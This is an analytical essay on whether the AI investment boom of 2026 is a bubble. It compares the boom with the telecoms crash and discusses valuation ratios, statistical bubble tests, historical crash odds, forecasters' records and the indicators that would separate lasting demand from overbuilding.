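Revenue growth is the clearest difference in AI's favour. WorldCom's sales of internet connections to businesses rose from $1.6 billion to $2.5 billion in 2000, which was excellent growth but far slower than the labs'. Investors can also check growth sooner than they could during the telecoms boom. The myth about internet traffic lasted for about five years because carriers published so little. The confusion over OpenAI's annualised revenue in the autumn of 2026 lasted about a month, and Anthropic's slower third quarter became public within weeks.

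AI servers also have shorter lives than fibre. If capacity in 2001 was 125 times too large and traffic doubled every year, the excess would have taken seven years to absorb. Fibre would still be usable after that long, and *The Capex Cycle* concludes that the case for it eventually proved right. AI servers would be worn out or obsolete by then. Their short lives would help the surviving owners, though, because a glut of chips, unlike a glut of fibre, would shrink by itself once companies stopped buying.

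### Who kept the gains?

Krugman argues that the internet was a hugely important technology, but that the companies that spent the most on it in the dot-com years captured little of the gain. He therefore finds today's valuations hard to understand, although he remains unsure whether AI is a bubble.

Most of the gain from the telecoms boom went to people who used the networks, and to companies such as Google that built services on cheap capacity. Buyers of failed networks also did well. Caslon cites an OECD estimate that foreign buyers paid $4 billion between 2000 and 2004 for American-owned networks that had cost more than $30 billion.

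Defenders of the AI boom reply that today's builders own the services as well as the infrastructure. Fibre companies earned fees for carrying data but nothing from what people did with it. Google runs its own models in its own data centres and uses them to sell advertising, subscriptions and cloud services. If computing became very cheap, Google would lose money on its data centres but pay less to run everything else.

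WorldCom went bankrupt even though it owned a service, selling long-distance calls as well as capacity. People replaced those calls with e-mail and mobile phones, and Starr names the falling revenue from long-distance calls as a principal factor in the bankruptcy. New technology can similarly take customers from an established builder's older business, as chatbots might do to Google's search engine. Owning the service also helps less when customers can switch easily, which is Furman's concern about AI models.

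The reply is therefore convincing for Meta, which uses AI mainly to improve advertising that it alone can sell, and fairly convincing for Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It is weakest for Oracle's AI business and for CoreWeave. They mostly rent capacity to a few labs, so they would gain little from cheaper computing, and both already borrow at high interest rates.

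## Can price tests and measures of hype detect a bubble in advance?

Telecoms investors got proof of overbuilding only after the crash. Analysts who want an earlier warning compare share prices with profits, test whether prices are growing explosively, check how often similar booms ended in crashes, and try to measure hype. In 2026 these methods gave conflicting results on whether AI was a bubble.

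### Cheap against forecasts, expensive against history

The forward price-to-earnings ratio (forward P/E) is a share's price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next 12 months. The S&P 500's forward P/E peaked at 24.4 on 23 March 2000, according to *Highest Forward 12-Month P/E Ratio For the S&P 500* (Butters, 2024). It came close to that level again during the AI boom, when Butters put it at 23.1 on 29 October 2025. FactSet, the data firm where Butters works, reported 22.0 at the end of that year.

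The ratio then fell while shares rose to their record, because profit forecasts rose faster. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026) reported that by 21 October the index had gained 13.3% for the year, less than half as much as the forecasts. That implies a ratio of about 19, close to the ten-year average of 19.1. The ratio was 17.7 on 5 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). By 20 November it was 16.4, its lowest since the bear market of 2022, according to Yardeni's *US MARKETS CALL* (2026).

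The ten-year P/E, which the economist Robert Shiller made popular, gives a different picture. It divides the price by average profits over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation. The Culled Criterion's *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026) put it near 39 on 7 November, more than double its long-run average and not far below its level in 2000. Average profits over ten years barely change in a few weeks, so the ratio on nearby dates can be estimated from the index:

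| Date | Forward P/E | Ten-year P/E |
|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | 24.4 | About 43 |
| October 2026, near the record | About 19 | About 41 |
| Early November 2026 | 17.7 | About 39 |
| 20 November 2026 | 16.4 | About 36 |
| 4 December 2026 | About 17 | About 38 |

The two ratios differ because profits have jumped. Suppose a company earned $10 a share in each of eight years, then $15, then $30. At $450 a share, its stock costs 15 times its latest profit but 36 times its ten-year average. If profits stay at $30, the price is ordinary, but if they fall back to $10, buyers will have paid 45 times earnings.

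Over 25 years, analysts' forecasts of S&P 500 profits a year ahead were too high by an average of 5.9%, according to MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). Correcting for that error raises the index's ratio of price to forecast profits in early December only from 17 to about 18. A collapse in AI spending would matter much more. On 20 November, Nvidia's price was just 8.1 times its forecast profits, which implies that analysts expected it to earn roughly $400 billion, about a tenth of the index's profits.

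That price may not be a bargain. If Nvidia paid out all its profits and investors required a 10% return, 8.1 times next year's profit would be a fair price if profits then shrank by about 2.3% a year for ever. The price would be far too high if profits collapsed as Lucent's did. Yardeni warned that if tighter export controls reduced demand for chips, profits would grow more slowly or fall soon after the drop in the ratio.

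Shares also look less expensive against bonds than they did in 2000. On 5 November, forecast profits were 5.6% of the S&P 500's price, nearly 0.8 percentage points more than ten-year government bonds paid. In March 2000, forecast profits were 4.1% of the price, about two points less than bonds paid.

A ratio can correctly signal that shares are too expensive, but do so years early. Shiller drew attention to high share prices in December 1996, and they doubled before they fell.

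### How a test for explosive prices works

Statistical tests for bubbles use the fact that the bubble part of a price has to keep growing at the required rate of return. The $80 share with a fixed $5 dividend rose to $83, then $86.30, then $89.93, and each rise was 10% larger than the one before. Its price in any year, Pₜ, follows from the previous year's price, Pₜ₋₁:

Pₜ = 1.1 × Pₜ₋₁ − 5

With real prices, analysts estimate the two numbers from the data:

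Pₜ = μ + δ × Pₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here μ is a constant and eₜ is a random error. If δ is 1, the price is a random walk, and its next move doesn't depend on how high it already is. If δ is above 1, a higher price tends to bring a larger rise, which statisticians call explosive growth. The full equation also includes recent price changes.

The economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published a widely used version of the test in 2015. It has five steps:

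1. Take a short run of prices ending on a chosen date, estimate δ, and divide the amount by which it exceeds 1 by its standard error. The result is a score.
2. Move the start of the run back one period at a time, calculate a new score each time, and keep the highest.
3. Repeat this for every later end date.
4. Simulate thousands of random walks and find the score that only 5% of them exceed.
5. Date the start of the explosive period to the first day the real score passes that threshold, and its end to the day the score drops back.

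An earlier version of the test, by Phillips, Yangru Wu and Yu, always starts from the first price in the data. An early boom and crash can then hide a later bubble, because the price seems to rise and fall back over the period as a whole. Trying many start dates avoids this problem.

Neither version can distinguish a bubble from fast growth in profits. The other $80 share, whose dividend grows by 3.75% a year, has no bubble, but its price follows Pₜ = 1.0375 × Pₜ₋₁, so its δ is above 1 too. Dividing each price by the next dividend separates the two cases. The ratio stays at 16 for the share without a bubble and rises from 16 to 16.6 and then 17.3 for the share with one.

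### Which AI shares grew explosively?

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, applied a modified form of the earlier version to 12 technology and chip companies, using daily prices from 2018 to early 2026. They allowed for changes in volatility, because a burst of large price swings can look like explosive growth. They also ignored alarms that lasted less than two months.

| Company or index | Explosive period |
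|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC | From September 2025, still under way in early 2026 |
| Alphabet and Micron | From October 2025, still under way in early 2026 |
| Meta, Broadcom, Palantir and ASML | Short episodes |
| Apple, Microsoft and Amazon | None lasting |
| Nasdaq index, 2020–26 | None |

These results depend heavily on the method. For 2022 to 2026, the older test found explosive prices at 11 of the 12 companies and the new one at six. Sarkar and Wells reasonably call the older result implausible. But of their 95% confidence intervals for δ, only Micron's lay entirely above 1. For most of the other companies, a random walk also fits the data.

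Sarkar and Wells tested prices without dividing them by profits, and their threshold for the start of an episode is low. With 1,000 daily prices, an estimated δ of about 1.0007 is enough. A share that rose by 0.07% a day, or about 19% a year, would meet that threshold even if its growth rate stayed constant. Nvidia's episode began after an earnings surprise, and Micron's came as advanced memory grew scarce, so rising profits could explain both.

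The test can also miss bubbles. In simulations, it detected the start of 98% of bubbles that began early in the data but only 64% of short ones that began halfway through. It allows only one episode per share, so it could not have found a second bubble in Nvidia after 2024.

The signals are a poor guide to when to sell. Sarkar and Wells date the start of the dot-com bubble to April 1995, when the Nasdaq Composite was below 1,000. The index bottomed at 1,114 in 2002, so an investor who sold on that signal would have received less than the lowest price after the crash. Their end date, September 2000, was more useful because it came six months after the peak but before most of the fall.

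In the AI boom, the alarms for TSMC and Micron began in autumn 2025. An index of chip makers then doubled in the first half of 2026 and was still well up for the year in mid-November.

### How often industries crash after their shares double

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You looked for every case since 1928 in which a US industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had also beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. Of the 40 cases they found, 21 ended in a crash, defined as a fall of 40% or more from a high within the next two years.

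| Two-year rise, both in total and above the market | US industries that crashed | Industries in other countries that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Any industry in any two years | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% (21 of 40) | 50% (53 of 107) |
| At least 150% | 80% (12 of 15) | 67% (34 of 51) |

The 40 industries' average returns after these run-ups were still about the same as the market's, at 7% in the first year and zero over two years. The 21 that crashed lost an average of 42% over two years, while the other 19 gained 46%, so their returns cancelled out. Health-care shares doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years.

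The industries that crashed usually kept rising first, by 30% on average over about half a year. In nine of the 21 cases the fall began within three months, and those industries lost 41% in the first year. The other 12 gained 22% over the same period, so an investor who bet against them would have lost money at first.

After rises of 150%, average returns did fall behind the market, by 10 percentage points over two years, but with only 15 cases that could be chance. Even the larger set of 40 cases are not all independent, because four came from the dot-com boom and several others from the boom of 1929.

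Chip makers had almost certainly passed the 100% mark by mid-June 2026. On this record, the odds of a 40% fall within two years were roughly even, compared with one in seven for an ordinary US industry. By mid-November the chip index had already fallen by at least 30%.

Sales growth did not help identify which of the US run-ups would crash. That weakens the argument that AI shares are safe because the sales are real. Crashes were more common after run-ups in which volatility rose, companies issued more shares, prices accelerated, and young companies outperformed older ones.

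### Measuring hype

One of those warning signs is the sale of new shares, a common measure of hype. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Too few investors wanted shares in the neocloud Firmus in October, but investors eagerly bought Anthropic's in November. In a general mania, they would probably have bought both.

Trading by small investors is another common measure of hype, because amateurs tend to join a boom late. But Greenwood, Shleifer and You found that total trading was heavy both in run-ups that crashed and in those that didn't.

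Researchers can also measure hype by counting how often news stories and social media posts mention a company and scoring their tone. Wang and Chen describe a method that combines such a score with a price test called LPPL (log-periodic power law), which looks for accelerating price growth with increasingly frequent swings. But news coverage also grows when a product succeeds. If articles about AI triple while AI revenue triples, the extra articles are not a sign of a bubble. Wang and Chen accept that these measures can identify hype but not value.

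Surveys ask investors what returns they expect. High expectations after a long rise in prices may mean that investors are simply assuming the rise will continue. Pessimistic answers don't rule out a bubble, because investors who fear a crash may still hold shares for the gains in the meantime.

Krugman has observed that the popular mania of earlier bubbles seems absent this time. This is good evidence against a repeat of the dot-com boom, when the public rushed to buy shares in companies with hardly any sales. It is weaker evidence against a bubble in AI as a whole, because much of the money has gone into private labs, neocloud bonds and data-centre loans, which the public rarely buys directly. Savers with index funds also own a lot of AI stock, whether or not they are excited about it.

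### When a high price is rational

High prices can be rational when nobody knows how much a new technology will earn. The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi have shown that uncertainty about growth can raise a share's value, because fast growth adds more than slow growth takes away. The $5 dividend shows why. If investors require a 10% return and dividend growth will average 4%, the share's value still depends on how uncertain that growth is:

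| Possible dividend growth | Value if growth is low | Value if growth is high | Fair price today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% for certain | – | – | $83 |
| 2% or 6%, equally likely | $62.50 | $125 | $94 |
| 0% or 8%, equally likely | $50 | $250 | $150 |

In the last case, the price falls by two-thirds if the dividend turns out not to grow. People would probably call that a burst bubble, although $150 was a fair price when investors paid it.

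Pástor and Veronesi (2009) describe another way for this to happen in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*. While a new technology is small, investors can limit its risk by owning other assets. If it spreads through the whole economy, they can no longer avoid the risk, so they require a higher return and prices fall even though the technology has succeeded. This partly fits the fall of November 2026, when investors seem to have demanded a higher return for bearing risk, but it doesn't explain why they changed their minds within six weeks.

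Furman makes the simpler argument that a small chance of an enormous win can justify a valuation. Anthropic was worth $1.414 trillion at its offer price. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that it will dominate its industry in ten years and expect it to be worthless otherwise. To earn an average of 10% a year, they need Anthropic to be worth about $37 trillion if it wins, which is more than a year of US output. If it would still be worth $1 trillion without winning, they need about $28 trillion. If the chance of winning is 30% and the company would otherwise be worthless, they need about $12 trillion.

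The argument works only if the winner can keep its profits, but Furman himself thinks customers can switch labs easily. Rival labs' chances of dominating the same market also can't total more than 100%. If three labs were each priced as if they had a 40% chance, the total would be 120%, so at least one would be overpriced.

There is some evidence that uncertainty doesn't explain every boom. If it did, facts that investors already knew should not predict poor returns, but Greenwood, Shleifer and You found at least five warning signs that did, even after correcting for the number they had tried. Investors may have accepted lower returns because those run-ups were less risky than they looked, but it is hard to see why they would do so for industries with rising volatility.

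### What each indicator can and cannot show

Wang and Chen advise combining several kinds of evidence, but this works only if the indicators draw on different facts. A high ten-year P/E, an alarm from a test for explosive prices and a doubled share price may all reflect the same rise in prices, so together they may provide little more evidence than any one of them. Share sales, surveys and companies' revenue provide more independent evidence.

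| Indicator | Reading for AI in 2026 | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward P/E | Well below 2000 | How much investors pay for forecast profits | Whether the forecasts are right |
| Ten-year P/E | Close to 2000 | Whether prices are high relative to past profits | Whether profits have risen for good |
| Explosive-price test | Alarms for TSMC, Alphabet and Micron, none for the Nasdaq index | When a price began to grow unusually fast | Whether profits justify the rise, or when it will end |
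| Earlier run-ups | Chip makers above the 100% mark | The rough odds of a crash within two years | Whether prices were too high |
| Hype | Mixed | How eager investors are | What the shares are worth |

The record of earlier run-ups is the most useful of these for judging risk, because investors can act on the odds it provides. Someone with half their savings in chip shares had good reason to sell some in June, even if they believed the price was fair. But the odds gave little reason to bet on a fall, since nearly half of such industries didn't crash and most of those that crashed rose further first.

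## Which findings would tell a lasting shift from a bubble?

Price tests can't determine whether future profits will justify today's share prices. Company results, chip rental prices and borrowing costs over the next year or two could give a much better indication. A lasting shift and a bubble can also happen together, as they did with the internet.

### Four possible outcomes

The boom could lead to repayment, overbuilding, repricing or collapse. Repayment means customers keep buying AI and pay enough for the builders to earn the return they need. Overbuilding means customers keep buying, but competition among data centres pushes prices too low for the builders to recover their money. Repricing means the data centres earn enough, but share prices stay down because investors had paid too much. Collapse means customers stop paying for much of the AI they now use.

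Demand lasts in three of these outcomes, so proof that AI is useful would rule out only a collapse. November's correction is compatible with every outcome, because prices can fall for a while even if the investment is eventually repaid.

| Measure | Repayment | Overbuilding | Repricing | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers after a price rise | Most stay | Few rises, because rivals undercut them | Most stay | Many leave |
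| Lab margins | High | High or low | High | Losses grow |
| Paid use outside programming | Grows fast | Grows, but too slowly to fill the capacity | Grows fast | Stalls |
| Chip rents | Fall slowly | Fall fast | Fall slowly | Fall fast |
| Hyperscalers' spending plans | Rise with revenue | Cut once a glut appears | Little changed | Cut sharply |
| Credit spreads | Narrow | Wide for weaker builders | Widen briefly | Wide for many borrowers |
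| Profit forecasts | Met | Cut for builders and chip makers | Met while prices fall | Cut across the industry |
| Productivity | Rises over years | Rises over years | Rises over years | No lasting gain |

Chip rents are the most useful measure for telling these outcomes apart, because they fall fast only if capacity exceeds demand. Paid use outside programming can then distinguish an overbuilding from a collapse. No measure in the table clearly separates a repayment from a repricing, because the businesses would do equally well in both and only share prices would differ.

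AI labs' profit margins are hard to interpret because a glut makes computing cheaper, so a lab that rents at short notice could become more profitable while data-centre builders lose money. Anthropic would gain less, because it can't cancel most of its contracts.

User numbers are weak evidence of which outcome is under way. They would rise in a repayment, an overbuilding or a repricing, and could rise for a while before a collapse, because a subsidised product attracts people who would never pay its full cost. High spending plans are also weak evidence, as Britain's railways showed, but a cut in them would be informative.

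### Thresholds and dates

These thresholds are judgements, based where possible on what the companies need to break even. The dates follow the publishers' usual timetables and US filing rules.

| Measure | Threshold | Publisher | Next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers after a price rise | A 10% rise costs a lab more than a tenth of its usage | Nobody; Anthropic reports only net revenue retention | Anthropic's annual report, due by 31 March 2027 |
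| Lab margins | Anthropic earns less than $1.72 per dollar of computing | Anthropic | By 31 March 2027 |
| Paid use outside programming | Average spending passes $150 a month per user, double the present ceiling | Anthropic, in its prospectus; no regular series | Possibly in the annual report |
| Chip rents | The rent on a given chip halves within a year | Private price trackers | Daily |
| Hyperscalers' spending plans | Plans for 2027 drop below the $800 billion of 2026 | The five largest builders | Oracle in December; the others in late January and early February |
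| Credit spreads | The average spread on investment-grade bonds is a percentage point above its October level | Bond index firms; the Federal Reserve twice a year | Daily; the Fed in spring 2027 |
| Profit forecasts | Analysts cut a quarter's forecast by more than 6% in two months | FactSet | 11 December 2026 |
| Productivity | Growth averages more than 3% a year for two years | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Early February 2027 |

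The margin threshold is hard to meet. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion under its computing contracts in the 12 months after September 2026. To earn $1.72 for each of those dollars, as it did in the third quarter, it needs about $120 billion of revenue, 50% more than its annualised rate of about $80 billion in October. If revenue stayed at that rate, Anthropic would have about $10 billion left for wages and all other costs, which came to nearly $8 billion in the third quarter alone.

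The threshold for rents is half of Morgan Stanley's estimate of $22.9 billion a year per gigawatt. That is about $11.5 billion, roughly what Goldman Sachs says the builders need. If data centres cost as much to build as Klement thinks, rents have almost no room to fall.

The profit threshold is about twice the normal cut to analysts' forecasts. Analysts usually start too high. InvestorPlace's *Is This an AI Bubble?* reports FactSet figures showing that, over the past 20 years, they have lowered their forecasts for a quarter by an average of 3.2% during its first two months.

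You and Bye suggest a further threshold, based on demand. If AI models keep improving and the two largest labs' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, they expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually, even if the models stop improving then, because customers would still be adopting what already exists. The labs' combined revenue was about $130 billion a year in the autumn, so it would have to more than double. Reaching $300 billion would make a collapse unlikely, but it wouldn't rule out overbuilding, since a trillion dollars a year is less than half of what researchers say the builders need by 2030.

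Productivity is the slowest of the eight measures. Two years of productivity growth above 3% would be good evidence against a collapse, but by then today's chips would be a third of the way through the usual six-year depreciation schedule.

### How much one finding should change a belief

A finding matters to the extent that it is more likely in one outcome than in another. Odds make this easy to calculate. If the odds of a bubble are the chance that there is one divided by the chance that there isn't, then

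New odds = old odds × (chance of the finding if there is a bubble) / (chance of the finding if there isn't)

Someone who thinks a bubble is 50% likely has odds of 1 to 1. A finding that is three times as likely in a bubble as in a lasting shift raises those odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. The same finding would raise an estimate of 20% to 43%, and an estimate of 90% to 96%.

Rising user numbers are weak evidence against a bubble. If they are 95% likely without a bubble and 80% likely with one, a rise lowers a 50% belief in a bubble only to 46%. On the same assumptions, a fall is four times as likely in a bubble, so it would raise that belief from 50% to 80%.

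The calculation also works with four outcomes. Suppose all four seem equally likely at first. Chip rents then halve within a year, and the labs' revenue still grows by more than half. The chances in this table are invented to show the method:

| | Repayment | Overbuilding | Repricing | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that rents halve | 10% | 60% | 10% | 80% |
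| Belief after rents halve | 6% | 38% | 6% | 50% |
| Chance that revenue grows by more than half | 90% | 70% | 80% | 5% |
| Belief after both findings | 14% | 67% | 13% | 6% |

After the first finding, a collapse seems the most likely outcome. The second finding makes it the least likely.

Two independent findings that are each three times as likely in a bubble as in a lasting shift would raise the probability of a bubble from 50% to 90%. As with the price tests, findings with a common cause count only once. For example, Oracle's falling shares and rising borrowing costs both reflect doubts about OpenAI.

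### Do rising profit forecasts rule out a bubble?

Record profits don't rule out a bubble, because whether a company's shares are overpriced depends on all of its future payments to shareholders, and this year's profits may not last. Some investors still conclude that there can't be a bubble, even when prices fall, because profit forecasts for the S&P 500 have risen so fast that the index looks cheaper relative to those forecasts than it did a year ago. InvestorPlace calls record profits and a classic bubble "definitionally at odds".

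In *A pessimistic take on optimistic growth forecasts*, Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, traces the milder view that profit growth justifies high prices to the strategist Ed Yardeni. Yardeni raised his S&P 500 target in May 2026 because profits were rising. He wrote in Yardeni QuickTakes that the market looked cheap unless investors' hopes for long-term growth were dashed, as they had been after 2000.

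Profits were still rising when the S&P 500 peaked in March 2000. The index ended the year about 9% lower, yet its companies' profits for the year rose by 10% to 11%, according to *S&P 500 Earnings Often Miss the Signal Before a Market Peak* (2025). Quarterly profits peaked in the second quarter. Technology shares began their worst fall in early 2001, after Cisco issued a profit warning. In the next crash, forecasts of the coming year's profits kept rising until July 2008, nine or ten months after the market's peak.

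Profit forecasts for the coming 12 months can also rise while analysts are becoming more pessimistic. Yardeni and Abbott (2020), in *S&P 500 Earnings, Valuation & the Pandemic*, explain that the forecast is a weighted average of expected profits for this year and next, with the weight shifting towards next year as the months pass. Suppose that in January analysts expect profits of $100 this year and $115 next year, so the 12-month forecast is $100. By July they have cut these to $97 and $110, but the forecast now weights the two years equally, so it has risen to $103.50.

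Yardeni and Abbott tracked analysts' profit estimates for each year from 1980 to 2019. Analysts lowered their estimates over time for 31 of the 40 years, including 2000 and 2001, even though profits were still growing in 2000.

Analysts have raised their profit forecasts in 2026, but mostly for AI infrastructure companies. Phillips (2026), in *S&P 500 Other Than AI Infrastructure Is Growing at 0%*, reports figures from the strategist Lance Roberts. Between January and May, analysts raised their 2027 forecasts by 32% for AI infrastructure companies and 19% for energy companies, but hardly changed them for the rest of the index. The increase for AI infrastructure largely reflects the hyperscalers' spending plans, so it's weak evidence that the spending will pay off.

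Some of the reported profits also come from rising asset prices. DSHR's Blog (2026) cites a calculation that $69.2 billion of gains outside the main businesses of Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia raised the S&P 500's first-quarter profits by about 12%. Without those gains, profits would have grown by about 15% instead of the reported 28.6%. That is still good growth, but some of the gains could reverse if the companies had to write down their investments.

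John Higgins of Capital Economics told Fortune in March that there might be a bubble in the "fundamental side of things", meaning in profits. Prices could then look reasonable relative to profits that can't last.

Long-term profit forecasts are the most worrying. In May analysts expected S&P 500 profits to grow by 20.2% a year over the next three to five years, above the dot-com peak of 18.6%. Lamont says their forecasts have averaged 13% since 1985, while actual growth has been about 7%. Five years of growth at 20.2% would multiply profits by 2.5. If analysts are too high by their usual six points, profits would nearly double, ending up 23% below the forecast.

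Researchers disagree about whether analysts' optimism predicts poor returns. *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2023) found that it does, because good news leads investors to expect too much. *IBES and Market Returns* (Iachan and Riva, 2024) found only limited evidence and showed that earlier results depended on the years and controls chosen. The evidence that analysts' forecasts are inaccurate is therefore stronger than the evidence for selling shares when analysts are optimistic.

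Forecasts rose while prices fell before both the crash of 2000–02 and the worst of 2008, so rising forecasts can't rule out a bubble. A sharp cut to forecasts would be more informative but might come too late to help investors.

### How well have forecasters done?

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of predictions and concluded that most people had underestimated AI progress (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

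Revenue forecasts were among the clearest misses. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that many thought extreme, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd forecast $225 billion by the end of 2026, but accepts that this may be too high.

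Some forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was close on most of the benchmarks it covered. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. But they underestimated progress by 20 points on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

Todd's scores are good evidence against the view that AI's abilities and sales were mostly hype. They don't cover share prices or returns on data centres, so they can't show whether the investment will be repaid or whether companies have built too much.

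Predictions of a crash have a poor record so far. In February, Fortune reported that Capital Economics expected the stock market bubble to burst in 2027. In March, the investor Bill Gurley said the AI bubble was about to burst. In April, Fortune's *The AI trade is over* (2026) reported that the euphoria had already ended. The market reached its record high six months later. Late in 2025, Roberts called a cut to 2026 profit forecasts a "near-guarantee", according to Taggart in *Earnings Estimates Are At Record Extremes*, but analysts raised the forecasts.

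Such failures make Furman cautious. He called Tesla a bubble in April 2017, when it was worth more than Ford or General Motors but made fewer than 100,000 cars a year, against their roughly 10 million. Its shares have since risen about 2,000%, as he said in the conversation that Krugman published, so they would have to fall about 95% to return to the 2017 price. Lamont made the same mistake in 2016 and now thinks the market was right.

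Tesla shows that a company can grow into a share price that seems absurd, but Cisco did not do the same for investors who bought in 2000. Tesla's example doesn't show how often this happens, because people remember it partly for being unusual.

Experts' own investments don't settle whether AI is a bubble. Bernstein describes AI as "probably a bubble", but the only thing he said about his investments was that he held no SpaceX shares. Furman keeps his savings in a fund that owns shares in companies around the world, including AI companies.

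Prediction markets seem to put the risk of a crash lower. On 10 October, four days after the S&P 500's record, Polymarket traders gave a 6% chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). Earlier that month, Henrikh's *Is AI a bubble?* (2026) reported market odds of 10% by New Year and 21% by mid-2027.

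The 6% covered less than 12 weeks, which would be about 24% over a full year if the risk stayed the same. Henrikh's 21% implies about 28% a year. Both are close to the rate for earlier industries whose shares had doubled, about half of which crashed within two years. The agreement may be partly luck, since that record counts a fall of 40% as a crash, and the report on Polymarket doesn't define a burst. A low price could also mean that traders saw no bubble or that they expected one to last past December.

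Both sets of odds are from before the November fall, so they are out of date. The traders' general record is not much help with rare events, because someone who always predicts that there will be no crash this month is also right most of the time. According to Thoelcke (2026), in *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop. Here's What They Predict for November*, Polymarket traders had predicted the direction of Nvidia's shares correctly nearly 79% of the time before they missed its fall in October.

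### What the companies don't publish

OpenAI's accounts are the most important missing information. A public filing would show its recent margins and how much its suppliers could lose if its revenue stayed flat.

The best evidence on customer loyalty would compare customers whose contracts renewed at a higher price with similar customers whose contracts had not yet come up for renewal, but no lab publishes this comparison. The labs also don't regularly report coding revenue separately, so outsiders can't tell whether office workers are becoming a second large market.

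The cloud companies could separate sales to AI labs from sales to everyone else, which would show how much of their growth depends on investors' money. Lenders need a list of the guarantees behind data-centre loans, naming each guarantor and the date the guarantee could fall due. Nvidia's late quarterly report should resolve some of the questions about its commitments.

The builders could do most to settle the dispute about overbuilding by breaking down their revenue by the year they bought the equipment that earned it. In the earlier example, $100 of chips had to earn about $46 a year. If $100 of chips bought in 2024 earned $46 in 2025 and $44 in 2026, the investment would be nearly on course. If they earned only $25 in 2026, it would be failing, even if every chip was still in use.
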